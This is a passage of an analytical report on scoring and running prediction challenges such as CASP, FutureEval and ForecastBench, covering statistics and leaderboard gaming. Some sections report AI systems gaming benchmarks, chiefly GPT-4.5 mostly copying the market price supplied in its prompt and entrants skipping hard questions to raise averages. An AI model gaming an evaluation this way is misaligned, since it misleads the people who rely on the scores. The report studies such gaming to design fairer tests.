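A predicted structure has thousands of coordinates, and assessors have to reduce the errors in them to a few numbers. The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS. Software lays the predicted backbone over the experimental one and checks one atom in each amino acid, the alpha carbon. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that can be brought within 1 ångström of their true positions, then repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages. If they are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 83.75.

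One bad region can't ruin this score, as it can an average distance. If a loose end of the chain points the wrong way, its atoms may be 40 ångströms out, but they lower the score no more than atoms 9 ångströms out would. The measure is less useful for very good models, because the score is 100 once every alpha carbon is within 1 ångström, even if the model could still be improved. It also leaves out the side chains that stick out from the backbone.

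The score also works poorly for proteins with two rigid parts joined by a hinge. A model could get both parts exactly right but the angle between them wrong, and score only around 50 because only one part can be overlaid on the real structure at a time. CASP therefore divides such proteins into compact units called domains and scores each one separately. Assessors also use LDDT, which compares the distances between neighbouring atoms in the model with those in the real structure and needs no overlay.

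For complexes, the main question is whether the chains touch in the right places. A contact is a pair of amino acids on different chains that come very close together, usually within 5 ångströms. CASP's interface contact score (ICS) combines precision *P*, the share of the model's contacts that are real, with recall *R*, the share of real contacts that the model contains:

ICS = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

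Suppose the real complex has 50 contacts and a model has 40, of which 30 are correct. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60, and the ICS, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. An ordinary average would be almost the same here, but it would be easy to exploit. A model with only one contact, a correct one, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02, so its ordinary average is 0.51, while its ICS is 0.04.

CAPRI sorts models of complexes into classes instead. According to Lensink's talk at the CASP16 conference, its assessors judge each model by the share of real contacts it recovers and by two measures of how far its atoms are out of place. They rate the model incorrect, acceptable, medium or high quality and award it 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. Biologists find classes easy to understand, but two almost identical models can score a point apart if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

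A crystal repeats without end, so crystallographers take a cluster of molecules from the experimental crystal, commonly 15 to 30, and look for the same arrangement in the prediction. If every molecule in the cluster has a counterpart within set limits on distance and angle, the structures match. The software then overlays the two clusters and calculates the root-mean-square distance between corresponding atoms, usually leaving out hydrogen. A small cluster can miss an error that occurs only every few layers, like the upside-down sixth layer in XtalPi's answer to the powder exercise.

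### Adding up standardised scores

A GDT_TS of 70 might be the best result on one protein and the worst on another. If organisers averaged raw scores, the ranking would depend mostly on the targets with the widest range of results. CASP converts each result to a z-score, which is the entrant's score minus the average for that target, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the entrants' scores are). A team gets +2 for scoring 94 on an easy target with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 2, or for scoring 70 on a hard target with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15.

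Assessors can then add up the results over all targets and over several measures. CASP's 2024 formula for complexes gave equal weight to six measures. Four mainly measure the contacts between chains and two measure the overall shape, so the contacts count for about two thirds of the total. That may well be right for complexes, but organisers should choose such a weighting deliberately rather than let it depend on which measures they happen to have.

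A few absurd models, perhaps from a software fault, can make the standard deviation so large that real differences between the other teams almost disappear. CASP usually calculates the scores, removes models more than two standard deviations below the average, and recalculates the scores. It then limits how much a bad result can lower a team's total. CASP's *TS Analysis*, the ranking for single proteins in 2024, gives one total in which scores below −2 count as −2 and another in which scores below 0 count as 0.

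Limiting how negative a score can be protects teams that try something new on a difficult target, which matters because a round of CASP is partly a search for new ideas. But it also rewards risk. Suppose a steady team scores +0.5 on each of ten targets, and a bold team scores +2 on four and −1.5 on six. With a limit of −2, the steady team wins by 5 points to −1. With a limit of 0, the bold team wins by 8 points to 5, although it did worse than average on six of the ten targets.

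The limit changed the ranking in CASP's *Multimer RNA Predictions Analysis*, which also covers the 2024 round. A group called Vfold came first with 8.0 points when negative scores counted as zero, but third with 2.4 when they counted down to a minimum of −2. Someone looking for promising methods might reasonably prefer the first ranking, but the second is more useful to a laboratory that wants one program to use on everything.

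Standardised scores also exaggerate small differences between nearly equal entrants. If most teams run a version of AlphaFold and score between 92 and 94, a one-point lead can raise a team's standardised score as much as a 15-point lead on a harder target. Organisers should publish the raw scores too.

### First choice or best of five

Scoring the best of a team's five models shows whether its method can produce a good structure. Scoring the model the team ranked first also tests whether the team can recognise that structure.

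Scoring a team's first choice can give a very different result from scoring the best of its five models. Suppose each of the five has an independent 30% chance of being right and the team can't tell which are good. Its first choice will be right 30% of the time, but at least one of the five will be right 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice the models tend to share errors, so the gap is usually smaller.

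Selection became more important once teams could easily generate thousands of models. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* credits generating and selecting from very large numbers of models as one reason the top groups clearly beat AlphaFold's default settings. CASP also tested selection separately in that round by asking entrants to find the best five among thousands of MassiveFold models (*Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16*, 2026). Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best methods for estimating accuracy were largely effective at picking complexes with accurate contacts between the chains. A team that generates good models but chooses badly among them might therefore improve a lot by using another team's selection method.

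The choice of main score should depend on what users can do with a prediction. A chemist who will spend months working from one structure needs the first choice to be right. A crystallographer with X-ray data, like Lupas's group, can test all five predictions against the data and keep the one that fits, so the score of the best one is a fair measure of how useful the method is to them.

Accepting only a short list of answers can hide what a method can do. The early crystal tests accepted only three structures per target, and Hunnisett and colleagues note that groups may have generated correct structures that they never submitted. Organisers can keep this information by collecting a long ranked list and reporting how often the correct answer is first, in the top five and anywhere on the list.

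### When an entrant misses a target

If organisers average scores over only the targets that an entrant attempted, the easiest way to improve is to skip the hard ones. For example, an AI system might have a Brier score of 0.05 on 60 easy questions and 0.20 on 40 hard ones. The table compares answering everything with skipping the hard questions. The baseline, a simple method that anyone can run, scores 0.18 on the hard questions.

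| Rule for missing answers | Answers all 100 | Skips the 40 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the average | 0.110 | 0.050 |
| Fill in 50% | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Fill in the baseline's forecast | 0.110 | 0.102 |

Filling in 50% for a missing forecast penalises skipping heavily, which is usually what organisers want. Filling in the baseline's forecast penalises it less and treats a missing answer as a decision to use the free alternative. This makes sense if a real user would do the same, but it can make an entrant who rarely improves on the baseline look better than they are. ForecastBench originally filled gaps in market questions with the crowd's forecast. Karger and colleagues conceded that some people might find this too generous, but reasoned that an entrant could have copied the same number from the website anyway. By August 2026, according to *The copier line*, the software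 filled missing forecasts with 50%, and models had to answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

Metaculus gives a peer score of zero for a missed question and ranks entrants by their total. Forecasters therefore gain by answering when they expect to beat the others and by skipping when they expect to do worse than average. Ranking by total also guards against luck, since a bot can get a high average from a handful of questions. But totals depend on how many questions an entrant answers as well as on skill, so Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th despite nearly matching the fourth-placed Pro's average. Publishing the average and the number of answers beside the total makes such cases easy to see.

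Fadini described a scheme for CASP16's test of selecting models that penalised groups for ranking models in the wrong order but added no penalty for skipping a target. A group could lower its total penalty under such a scheme by skipping targets, so organisers should compare the average penalty per target attempted and require a minimum number of attempts.

Entrants sometimes leave a target unanswered without choosing to. If the organisers' server fails or a target leaks, the fair course is to drop that target for everyone. If an AI system crashes or runs out of time, the missing answer should count against it, because anyone relying on the system would also have had no answer.

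## Working out how many questions are needed

In spring 2026, FutureEval's bot team scored an average of 1.25 points per question below the Pros over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Another 99 questions of the same kind would have given a different average, and the standard error measures how much such averages typically vary by chance. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which for 99 questions is 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.8 points.

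The standard error equals the standard deviation of single-question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Multiplying the standard error of 1.82 by √99 therefore gives a standard deviation of about 18 points. The score on a single question typically differed from the average by many times the gap that Metaculus was trying to measure.

### From the spread to the number of questions

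Suppose organisers want to detect a true gap of 2 points. They have to choose how often they will accept a false alarm when there is no gap, usually 5% of the time, and how often they want to detect the gap if it exists, usually 80%. The second figure is called the power of the test.

With a 5% false alarm rate, organisers call a gap real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, luck would push the measured gap below the line half the time. To clear the line 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. The number of questions *n* must therefore satisfy

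2 = 2.80 × 18.15 ÷ √*n*

which gives about 650 questions. Metaculus could write that many, since the forecasting company FutureSearch puts the number it has scored over its decade at about 12,000. But the Pros answer only about 100 per season, so the comparison would take six or seven seasons, and bot makers would change their models several times along the way. With 99 questions, the smallest gap that Metaculus had an 80% chance of detecting was about 5 points.

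For April to June 2025, the interval ran from −28.63 to −11.41 over 93 questions. The same calculation gives a standard error of 4.3 points and a standard deviation of about 42.

| True gap to detect | Questions needed with the spring 2026 spread | Questions needed with the April–June 2025 spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,600 | 13,700 |
| 2 points | 650 | 3,400 |
| 5 points | 100 | 550 |
| 10 points | 26 | 140 |

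Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, and so does doubling the spread. The 2025 test was still large enough for its purpose, because the Pros' lead of 20 points was more than four standard errors.

The spread was probably larger in 2025 because the two teams disagreed more. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a limit for forecasts scored by squared error. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *d*, the difference between their average scores over *n* questions has a standard deviation due to luck of at most *d* ÷ √*n*. FutureEval uses a logarithmic score, so this exact limit does not apply, but disagreement has a similar effect and large misses are penalized more heavily. If the bots give 5% to something that happens and the Pros give it 40%, the bots lose 208 points, which moves a 93-question average by more than 2 points. That season,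 as in earlier ones, Metaculus found more extreme scores in both directions than a bell curve would produce.

Multiple-choice questions may have contributed. The bots averaged −32.9 on 17 of them in 2025 and −5.02 on nine in spring 2026. But only about 3% of the 2025 variance (the square of the standard deviation) came from differences between the averages for the three question types, and the rest came from differences among questions of the same type.

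### Scoring both sides on the same questions

The estimate of 650 assumes that both teams answer every question. Suppose two forecasters have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.06 on an easy question, and 0.49 and 0.54 on one with a surprising outcome. Each forecaster's error rises by at least 0.45, but the difference between them rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. Analysing these differences, called a paired comparison, removes most of the luck that affects both sides.

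If the two sides' scores have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of questions needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this correlation in a worked example but puts the reduction at a third, and concludes that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. The paper's own formula gives a reduction of a half, which means about 730 questions.

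AI systems add another source of luck, because they can answer the same question differently on each run. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Organisers can reduce this luck by running a system several times and averaging its scores. For right-or-wrong questions with an even spread of difficulty, Miller calculates that averaging four runs halves the variance of a model's score, but that no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Organisers should average the scores and not the forecasts, because a combined forecast usually scores better than the single runs, so its score measures a different system.

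### Why related questions count for less

If polls underestimate one party everywhere, a forecaster who trusted them will be wrong about the presidency, the Senate and several states at once, because those questions partly test the same decision to trust the polls. Similarly, ForecastBench (2025) asks about each data series at eight dates, so a jump in a share price soon after the deadline can affect several answers.

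Suppose questions come in groups of *m*, and the gaps between two entrants' scores have a correlation of *r* within a group. Then *n* questions are worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, organisers would need 1,430 questions to get the information of 650.

The effect can be much larger or almost absent. Miller measured it on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%.

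When there is too little data to estimate the correlation, organisers can assign weights by judgement. In 2024 Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of *N* a weight of log₂(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1). It had asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. Each of those questions would get a weight of 0.25, so the group would count as 3.75 questions. Weighting made a large difference to an interim ranking that year. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three questions about geomagnetic storms were given less weight, and another fell from 18th to 36th although it had answered more than 100 questions.

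In spring 2026 all the questions in the comparison with the Pros had a weight of 1. If some of them were related, the true standard error was probably larger than 1.8, and more than 650 questions were probably needed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting for that would multiply the number of questions needed by about three to six.

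### The luck of the winner

A forecaster can beat a much more skilled one by luck. In MacKay's example, each event has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 percentage points off still beats a perfect forecaster about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400.

The more entrants there are, the more likely one is to be very lucky. Suppose 20 equally good entrants each have a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look, on average, about 3.4 points better than it is. With 100 entrants the figure is 4.6. It would be lower if many entrants used the same models and so had the same luck.

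Real entrants differ in ability, but the winner's score still tends to overstate how good it is. If entrants' true abilities vary about as much as their luck, the winner's lead over the average is likely to shrink by about half on new questions. In spring 2026, the top ten bots in FutureEval had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide on average. Metaculus concluded that none was clearly better than the others.

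A less accurate forecaster may be more likely to win a tournament than the best one. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the most accurate never won. The best entrants gave nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate entrants varied more, and a few were lucky enough to come out ahead. The effect was weaker when even the best entrants made sizeable errors. Aldous assumed that entrants make independent errors, which is unrealistic when they all read the same news.

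Systems often lose early leaderboard places for this reason. ForecastBench's preliminary list includes a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. By then only week-ahead forecasts can have resolved, so the outcomes all come from about the same week and many may be related. Three of the four Google DeepMind entries that were above the superforecasters' median in March 2026 had fallen below it by mid-April, and Good Judgment called the earlier result "noise in a small sample".

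That is the most likely explanation, because people noticed the entries when they were high, and entries just above a line are more likely than others to have had good luck. But the slip did not show that the three were worse than superforecasters, since a place just below the line is as uncertain as one just above it. By July, 17 entries were above the line, but they are not independent confirmations because all of them were compared with the same human score from 2024. If the superforecasters were unlucky that year, every AI system benefits.

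The number of attempts matters too. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a survey respondent warns that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." *The copier line* allowed for this when it tested whether each of 527 ForecastBench entries had beaten the market. Of these, 437 had clearly done worse. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by chance. Two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, but neither remained significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

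According to the analysis, the superforecasters and Cassi's system also deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human baseline from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which had drawn attention because it scored high on many of the same questions, so new questions would be a fairer test.

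An early lead can also disappear for reasons other than luck. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance of a yes. After a year, about two have resolved, both as yes, because no question can resolve as no until the ten years are over. At that point, a forecaster who said 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25 and is ahead of a forecaster who correctly said 20% and has a score of 0.64. By the end, the correct forecaster should have a score of about 0.16, while the other still has 0.25. Organisers can avoid this by leaving each question off the leaderboard until its planned resolution date.

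### What a test with seven targets can show

Suppose one group solves five of the seven targets in a crystal test and another solves three. If all the results are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.59. This means that if two equally good groups solved eight targets between them, their scores would differ by at least two more than half the time.

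Pairing the results by target hardly helps here. If the better group solved everything the other did plus two more targets, only those two count in the test, and the p-value is 0.5. To get below 0.05, a group would have to solve at least six targets that the other missed, even if it missed none that the other solved.

A success rate from seven targets is also very uncertain. Five out of seven is consistent with a true rate from 29% to 96%, and a group that fails on all seven could still have a true rate of about 40%. The choice of statistical method matters more with so few results. When Metaculus calculated intervals in 2024 for a bot with a total question weight of five, a standard t-test gave −115 to 130, while bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the existing results, gave −4 to 10. The narrow interval was misleading because redrawing five results can't produce kinds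 of outcome that weren't among them.

A small test can still show that a hard target is solvable. One correct crystal structure is enough if the answer was secret and a lucky guess was very unlikely, as with the powder target that only Neumann's team solved. Small tests can also show why methods fail, for instance when groups generate the right structure but rank it too low.

### Planning the number of questions

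1. Choose the smallest gap that would change a decision. On FutureEval's scale, 2 points means giving the actual outcome a probability about 2% lower, such as 49% where the other side says 50%. If that wouldn't affect which forecaster anyone uses, a test for a 5-point gap needs far fewer questions.
2. Estimate the spread from a pilot with similar entrants, questions and scoring. The number needed is 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)². A pilot of 20 questions can put this number out by a factor of about two, and by more if a few extreme scores dominate. With squared-error scoring, organisers can get a cautious estimate before any outcomes are known by using the typical difference between the two sides' probabilities as the standard deviation. If they differ by 0.1 and the gap to detect is 0.02, about 200 questions are enough.
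3. Allow for related questions and for losses. Organisers can spread the questions over more topics and weeks, or increase the number using the formula for groups. They should also write some spares, since Metaculus had to cancel 30 of its 327 questions in spring 2026.
4. Fix the main comparison before any results come in, including who is in each team, the scoring rule, the question weights and the date on which the test ends. Organisers who keep checking the results and stop as soon as the gap looks significant will get far more than 5% false alarms. If they want to name the best of many entrants, they should use one set of questions to choose it and another to measure how good it is.

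## Closing the ways to score well without predicting well

An entrant can score well by copying someone else's forecast or by learning an answer early. A company can also enter several systems and publicise only the best one. Many of these tactics break no rule, and some are hard to tell apart from skill. The remedies also have drawbacks, usually the loss of some targets or entrants.

### Copying the market's forecast

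Entrants on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard receive the market's forecast for each market question. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated that forecast. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the market's was half a percentage point.

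The exact matches are better evidence of copying than the correlation. According to *The copier line*, about half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those. For the same reason, it is hard to judge an anonymous entry called red-lizard, which was within half a point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. Its makers have not published what information the system had.

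A more direct test is to run the same model with and without the price, as ForecastBench does with its own basic models. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

Organisers can hide the market price from models, as ForecastBench does on its Baseline leaderboard. On market questions, the best Brier scores there improved by 0.036 a year, compared with only 0.015 on the Tournament leaderboard, where models can see the price. Copying the price had improved older models' scores, which hid some of the progress since.

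Hiding the market price doesn't work once a system can search the web. In the *Financial Times* test of interest rate forecasts that Good Judgment cites, according to the AI system's explanation of one forecast, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers." To keep prices from such a system, organisers have to write questions that no public site has forecast and keep their human baseline private, as Metaculus does. That means paying people to write and answer the questions.

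A system that only repeats market prices adds no value, because clients can read the prices for free, and it can't help with the many questions that have no market. Defenders of copying can argue that finding a good source is part of forecasting. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." An analyst who ignored an active market would be doing the job badly.

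Organisers can allow copying but give no credit for it by scoring the gain over the market, as ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard does. Copying the price in the prompt scores slightly below zero there, because that price is ten days older than the one used for scoring and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. *The copier line* recommends marking the copier's score on the leaderboard. In August 2026, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying the price in the prompt. The superforecasters scored 4.7 index points above the copier, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 above.

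Gains over a good market are small, so organisers need many questions to tell them from luck. Where there is no market, they can measure the gain over a simple bot instead.

### Leaks while a challenge is open

CASP has dealt with leaked answers for decades. In the 2006 round, its Prediction Center used software to watch for newly public structures and cancelled four of 104 targets because their structures came out early, down from eleven in the previous round. Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007), in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction center*, partly attribute the drop to giving human groups less time to predict, about three weeks, which better matched when laboratories release their structures.

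Short windows disadvantage methods that need weeks of computing. The organisers therefore extended the deadline for some of the most difficult targets, but encouraged teams to send a first version within three weeks. If the answer leaked after that, the organisers could still score the first version, which they had to do only once, for target T0295.

CASP has since cut the usual window to two weeks, and to two days for many RNA targets. It now loses more targets to unfinished experiments than to leaks. The organisers cancelled five of 98 targets in the 2022 round, all because the laboratories had no structure in time, according to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*. In a talk on the 2024 round, Andriy Kryshtafovych of the Prediction Center attributed three cancellations to missing structures and two to public preprints. The organisers also cancelled the first stage of one target after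 someone accidentally disclosed how many copies of each chain it had.

A published structure that only resembles the target is harder to deal with, because it gives away part of the answer. Organisers can score the published structure as if it were an entry and see how much the real entries improve on it. CASP's website has offered a version of this since 2006, with charts showing where each model is closer to the target than the best known relatives are. If hardly any entries improve on the published structure, the target is of little use for measuring prediction. Once an answer is fully public, organisers should cancel the target or, as in the seventh crystal test, tell everyone and report the results separately as not blind.

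In forecasting, leaks usually occur because the event has already happened when an entrant answers. Short answering windows also help here, but very short ones favour bots over people, who need time to read. In one of Metaculus's earlier bot tournaments, the Pros had two days to answer each question. Organisers who record the time of every entry can also discard any forecast made after the answer became public.

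An insider may leave no public trace. The best sign of inside knowledge is that an entrant does much better on targets from laboratories it has links with than on equally hard targets from elsewhere. Organisers can ask entrants to declare such links and can bar members of the laboratory that supplied a target, but in a small field this may exclude some of the best entrants.

### Prizes that reward exaggeration

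Under a proper scoring rule, reporting a forecaster's true belief gives the best expected score, but a forecaster competing for a single prize wants to finish first. Suppose ten people all believe an event has a 60% chance of happening. If they all say 60%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them says 100% instead, she wins alone whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

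This happened in 2017, when the data science site Kaggle ran a contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. This was within the rules, but Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that the organisers of such a contest get forecasts designed to win rather than to be accurate, and that entrants spend effort on predicting one another.

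Organisers can look for exaggeration by checking how often confident forecasts come true. If events an entrant gives a 95% chance happen only 80% of the time, the entrant may be exaggerating to win or may be overconfident, and organisers can't tell which from the scores.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it picks the winner by a fixed rule without any randomness. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecast will sometimes do just as well as the honest one. Their alternative is a lottery called ELF, in which better forecasts earn a better chance of the prize. With *n* entrants, each one's chance is

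(1 ÷ *n*) × (1 + *own score* − *average score of the others*)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over the questions. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so the way to get the best chance is to get the best expected score, and that means being honest. In the example with ten people, the one who exaggerates would cut her chance from 10% to 8.4%.

The drawback is that the best forecaster will usually lose. No entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of entrants, so even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance in a competition with 100 entrants.

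A second design, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster, but it may need a very large number. Suppose the best of ten entrants has a Brier score 0.05 lower than each of the others. That entrant would win 10.5% of the lotteries, and each rival would win about 9.9%. Finishing ahead of one particular rival 97.5% of the time would take about 25,000 questions. Comparing average Brier scores would take fewer than 150, provided the two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by no more than 0.3.

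I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are unrelated. Neither design works with the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. The two lotteries are therefore more useful for illustrating the problem than for running a tournament with a few hundred questions.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that any contest, whatever its design, needs a minimum number of events to reliably pick a forecaster close to the best. Halving the acceptable gap between the winner and the best entrant quadruples that minimum. Adding entrants raises it much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

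*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead can have a reason to be dishonest even when there are many questions, contrary to what many organisers assume. In one example, the leader knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a certain way, while the others know nothing and say 50%. If the leader honestly says 90%, it wins when more than 70% of the events go as expected. If it says 70%, it wins when more than 60% do, so the less accurate forecast is safer.

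With 32 events, this raises the leader's chance of winning only from about 99.92% to almost exactly 100%. But a leader who cares only about winning would still do it, and anyone who used the published forecasts would get probabilities that were 20 points off. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will stay close to honest if both think they can win and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes.

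The simplest remedy is to pay everyone according to their score, though Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that one large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to pay out. For an AI company, first place on a leaderboard may be worth more than the prize money anyway. Organisers can make first place matter less by grouping entrants on the leaderboard when their scores are too close to tell apart.

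### Many entries from one team, and entries that never arrive

A team that enters several similar systems gets several chances to be lucky. CASP's 2024 round had almost twice as many entrants as laboratories. CASP's *Registration Instructions* for 2026 generally allow the same set of people to register one ordinary group and one server. A team that wants more has to explain why, for example because it is testing two different methods. The organisers cancel unapproved extra registrations and can later disqualify groups that turn out not to differ in any valid way. These rules require case-by-case judgement, but a flat ban would prevent useful comparisons.

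ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, so a company could enter under a made-up name and reveal itself only if it did well. The scores would not show that this had happened. Organisers can require every team to identify itself to them and then publish all the names when the round ends, but some companies would stay away rather than risk a public failure. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) describes how CASP instead gives its assessors anonymised results. This protects the judging from bias without letting a team hide a bad result afterwards.

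Answering only some of the questions is easier to spot. In FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, the bots futuresearch and winstonBot had average scores high enough for the top five. But they answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions, and because Metaculus ranks by total score, they finished 41st and 21st. They may have chosen which questions to answer or had technical trouble.

No scoring rule can correct for a company that tests its system privately and doesn't enter because it expects to lose. Organisers can run publicly available systems themselves. AlphaFold3 came out in May 2024, just as CASP's round was starting, and the researcher Arne Elofsson supplied baseline predictions from it. But organisers can't run a model that hasn't been released, and they may get worse results from a released one than its developer would.

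### Human help for automatic entries

CASP keeps servers and human groups apart by sending each sequence directly to the servers and collecting their answers automatically. A team competing in both categories has to register twice under different names. The direct exchange makes cheating inconvenient, but the servers' 72-hour limit leaves plenty of time for someone to improve a model by hand, so CASP still depends largely on trust.

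It isn't always obvious what counts as human help. In his talk, Kryshtafovych showed an exchange with an operator who had tried to upload a model of a very large complex by hand after their server failed to deliver it. When the organisers asked what software had made "that yarn ball", the operator named an AlphaFold network and admitted not having looked at the result. This was human intervention, but it didn't affect the prediction. The rules should let people restart a machine or resend a file, but not choose between models or edit one.

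Signs of undeclared human help include answers that arrive only during working hours and scores that drop when the number of questions suddenly rises. ForecastBench's 24-hour deadline makes such help impractical. Metaculus requires prize winners to fill in a survey about their bots, but it presented the spring winner's description only as the maker's own account. Rerunning a few entries from the team's code is a stronger check, although commercial teams may refuse to hand over their code. An AI system can also give a different answer on each run, so organisers should check whether the reruns are consistently worse than the original entries, not whether they match exactly.

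*Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* notes that CASP also lets human groups see the servers' models before their own deadline. A human group can therefore start from the best of these models. This is within the rules, but it raises the same difficulty as copying a market price. To find out what the group added, assessors have to compare its entry with the server models it could have used.

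### Disputed outcomes and outcomes that entrants can influence

When a question is badly worded, entrants can score well by guessing how the organisers will read the rules. One FutureEval question, for example, was whether OpenAI would file for a share offering by mid-March. American companies can first submit a draft confidentially, so the rules for such a question need to state whether a draft counts.

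Automated question writing could make such problems more common. Good Judgment found in trials that AI systems assumed data existed when it did not and wrote ambiguous rules for settling outcomes. Organisers of structure challenges make similar mistakes. In 2024 CASP had to re-release five drug-like molecule targets because it had given the wrong chemical descriptions. It also re-released two proteins because almost no entrant had noticed that they form long filaments.

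If half the forecasts are near 5% and the other half near 95%, entrants have probably read the question in two different ways. Before a question opens, organisers can ask a few people to look for outcomes that the rules wouldn't settle. Organisers should also name a second source for the answer in case the first disappears. If there is still a dispute, the person who settles or cancels the question shouldn't know what anyone forecast, because one question can noticeably change a season's result. This checking takes time, and very precise wording can leave a question that is easy to settle but not quite the one people care about.

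Some entrants could know the answer to a question or even decide it. OpenAI's managers could have done both with the question about the share offering. Metaculus also asked questions about itself while its staff ran some of the bots. The risk there was small because those bots worked automatically and couldn't win prizes. Organisers can leave such questions out of any comparison involving the entrant concerned, but this leaves fewer questions that the entrants have in common.

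An entrant could sometimes score well by altering the source used to settle a question, without influencing the event itself. ForecastBench relied on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, to settle its question about Summer McIntosh's swimming record. There is no sign that anyone edited it to win, but the sport's governing body would be a safer source.

ForecastBench originally scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast, so an entrant could have placed bets to move that forecast towards its own answer. On Manifold, it could have done this with play money. Organisers can prevent this by scoring only resolved questions, but then they have to wait longer for results.

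### A checklist for organisers

- Find public forecasts and similar known structures before the challenge opens, and score them as if they were entries.
- Keep the window short. If some methods need longer, collect a first version early.
- State in advance what will happen to a target if its answer gets out, and record the time of every entry.
- Pay for good scores rather than first place if the budget allows.
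- Limit the entries per team, find out who is behind each one, and publish every result.
- Define the human help that automatic entries may have, and rerun a few of them.
- Ask someone to look for gaps in each question's rules, and give disputes to someone who hasn't seen the forecasts.
- Don't compare entrants on questions whose answers one of them could know or influence.

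## Budgeting for money, labour and delay

Organisers can often get a challenge's answers for free, but they have to pay people to collect and check the entries and run the scoring. A forecasting challenge also needs expert forecasters for comparison. In this table, figures marked "est." are estimates, and the others are published.

| | CASP | Seventh crystal test | FutureEval | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
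| Targets | 101 in 2024 | 7 | 300 to 500 questions a season | 500 questions every two weeks |
| Who supplies the answers | 56 laboratories in 2024 | University and company laboratories | Public events | Public events and data |
| Paid work | Prediction Center staff | CCDC staff | Metaculus staff and Pros | Institute staff |
| Unpaid work | Assessors, laboratories | Laboratories, outside referee | Bot makers who win nothing | Outside AI teams |
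| Money | $638,990 grant in fiscal 2024 | No figure available | About $175,000 a year in prizes; Pros $25,000 to $50,000 a season (est.) | No figure available |
| Computing | Entrants' own; no total | Entrants' own; figures on request | Bot makers' own, plus Metaculus's bots | Entrants' own, plus the institute's basic models |
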